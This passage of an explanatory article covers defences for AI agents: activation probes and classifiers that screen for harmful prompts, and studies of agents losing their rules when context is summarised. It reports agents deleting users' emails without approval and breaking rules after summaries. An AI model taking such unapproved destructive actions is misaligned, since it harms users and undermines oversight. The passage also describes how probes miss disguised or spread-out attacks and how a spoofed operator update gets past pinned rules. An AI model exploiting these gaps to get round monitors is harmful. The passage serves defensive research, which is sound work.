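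The researchers chose the probe in the fourth row, which scores every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest score:

score = max over *t* of (Σ *a*ⱼ *v*ⱼ / Σ *a*ⱼ)

The sums cover the ten tokens ending at position *t*. Here *v*ⱼ is how harmful token *j* looks, and *a*ⱼ is how much attention the probe gives it. Padding outside these ten tokens can't lower the score directly, and a single odd token is less likely to set off an alarm.

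These results informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini, but the chosen probe missed 42% of disguised attacks. Those attacks weren't written to evade the probe, so someone who could test prompts against it would probably succeed more often. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against adaptive attackers.

### Scanning in pieces or whole

A separate classifier can read a long input all at once or in pieces, which takes less compute. In a model with ordinary attention, the number of token comparisons grows with the square of the input's length, so reading a million tokens in 1,000 pieces of 1,000 tokens takes about a thousandth of the comparisons needed to read them all at once. An unsafe sentence also stands out more in a short piece, which should reduce the loss of detection that Chen, Wu and Hu measured in guardrails.

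But a classifier that reads each piece separately can't detect a request whose parts are harmless on their own, like the fragments that Fu and colleagues scattered through old books. Splitting an input into more pieces also makes a false alarm more likely. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless piece in 1,000, and the errors are independent, it will flag 63% of harmless inputs that consist of 1,000 pieces.

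Using a second model of similar ability to read everything could double the cost of a request, and that model may also miss parts of a long text. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper model, missed 55% of the long attacks in the Gemini tests.

A probe looks at the activations of ten tokens at a time. These activations can reflect earlier text because the main model has already read it. The chosen probe missed 3% of attacks that were in one place, but 26% of those that became clear only over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the whole conversation, missed 14%.

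Kramár and colleagues get the best results for the cost by combining a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than either detector alone. They also report that a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash can outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars are wide. The language model also never sees a spread-out attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless.

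### Rules lost in a summary

Scanning the input won't help if an agent loses its own instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in which Summer Yue's agent deleted her email. The test agent, based on gpt-oss-120b, was told to suggest deletions and wait for approval. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the software replaced its history with a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction.

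Repeating the instruction after the summary lowered the number to 13. In at least one session, the summary misstated the user's task as deleting promotional email, which may have conflicted with the repeated instruction.

Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. To preserve them, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model to copy any lasting instruction from each user message into a separate list, which the software attaches to every summary. This kept 90 to 95% of the instructions. When the main model then had to choose between an action that obeyed the instruction and one that didn't, it chose correctly 93 to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing. A web page can't easily add to the list because the small model reads only user messages, but the researchers didn't test the method against an attacker.

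Stronger models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Task scores barely fell because the agents could reread their files, so a developer who watched only the scores wouldn't notice the loss.

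Models can also stop following rules that are still in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while it always included a required incident number. Gamage reports that repeating the rules early enough restores compliance. These were formatting rules, however, and models may follow a ban on sharing passwords more reliably.

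### Attacks on the summary

An attacker can try to get a rule deleted when a model's history is summarised. In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked them to break it. The models never broke the rule when they had the full history, but they did 30% of the time when they had a summary instead. Planting a fixed instruction to leave out old rules did not raise the average rate (28%). When Chen chose the most effective of several wordings for each of three models, violations of company-specific rules rose to 65–100%.

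*Governance Decay* tests constraint pinning, a defence that copies the rules word for word into the context after every summary. Pinning added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, with or without the fixed attacks. In a separate test, models with pinned rules still completed 99% of permitted actions.

Chen then attacked the pinning. Surrounding the rule with 15 irrelevant ones had no effect. A planted message that posed as a policy update from the operator worked in 17% of attempts, and in 10% when the pinned text included a statement that nothing in the conversation could override it. With 60 attempts per version, that difference could be chance. The planted message is another case of role spoofing, which a list of rules in the prompt can't prevent if the model can't tell who wrote the update.

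A lost rule doesn't always lead to harm. Santos-Grueiro (2026) found in *Ghost in the Context* that rules in a protected part of the context survived, while rules in the ordinary history could disappear. However, a separate test of behaviour produced no unsafe actions in 90 attempts. He recommends that software check whether all the active rules fit before the model acts, and stop if they don't. He also recommends having software outside the model check each proposed action against the rules. This second check could have blocked the email deletions whatever the summary contained, but it works only for rules precise enough for software to apply.
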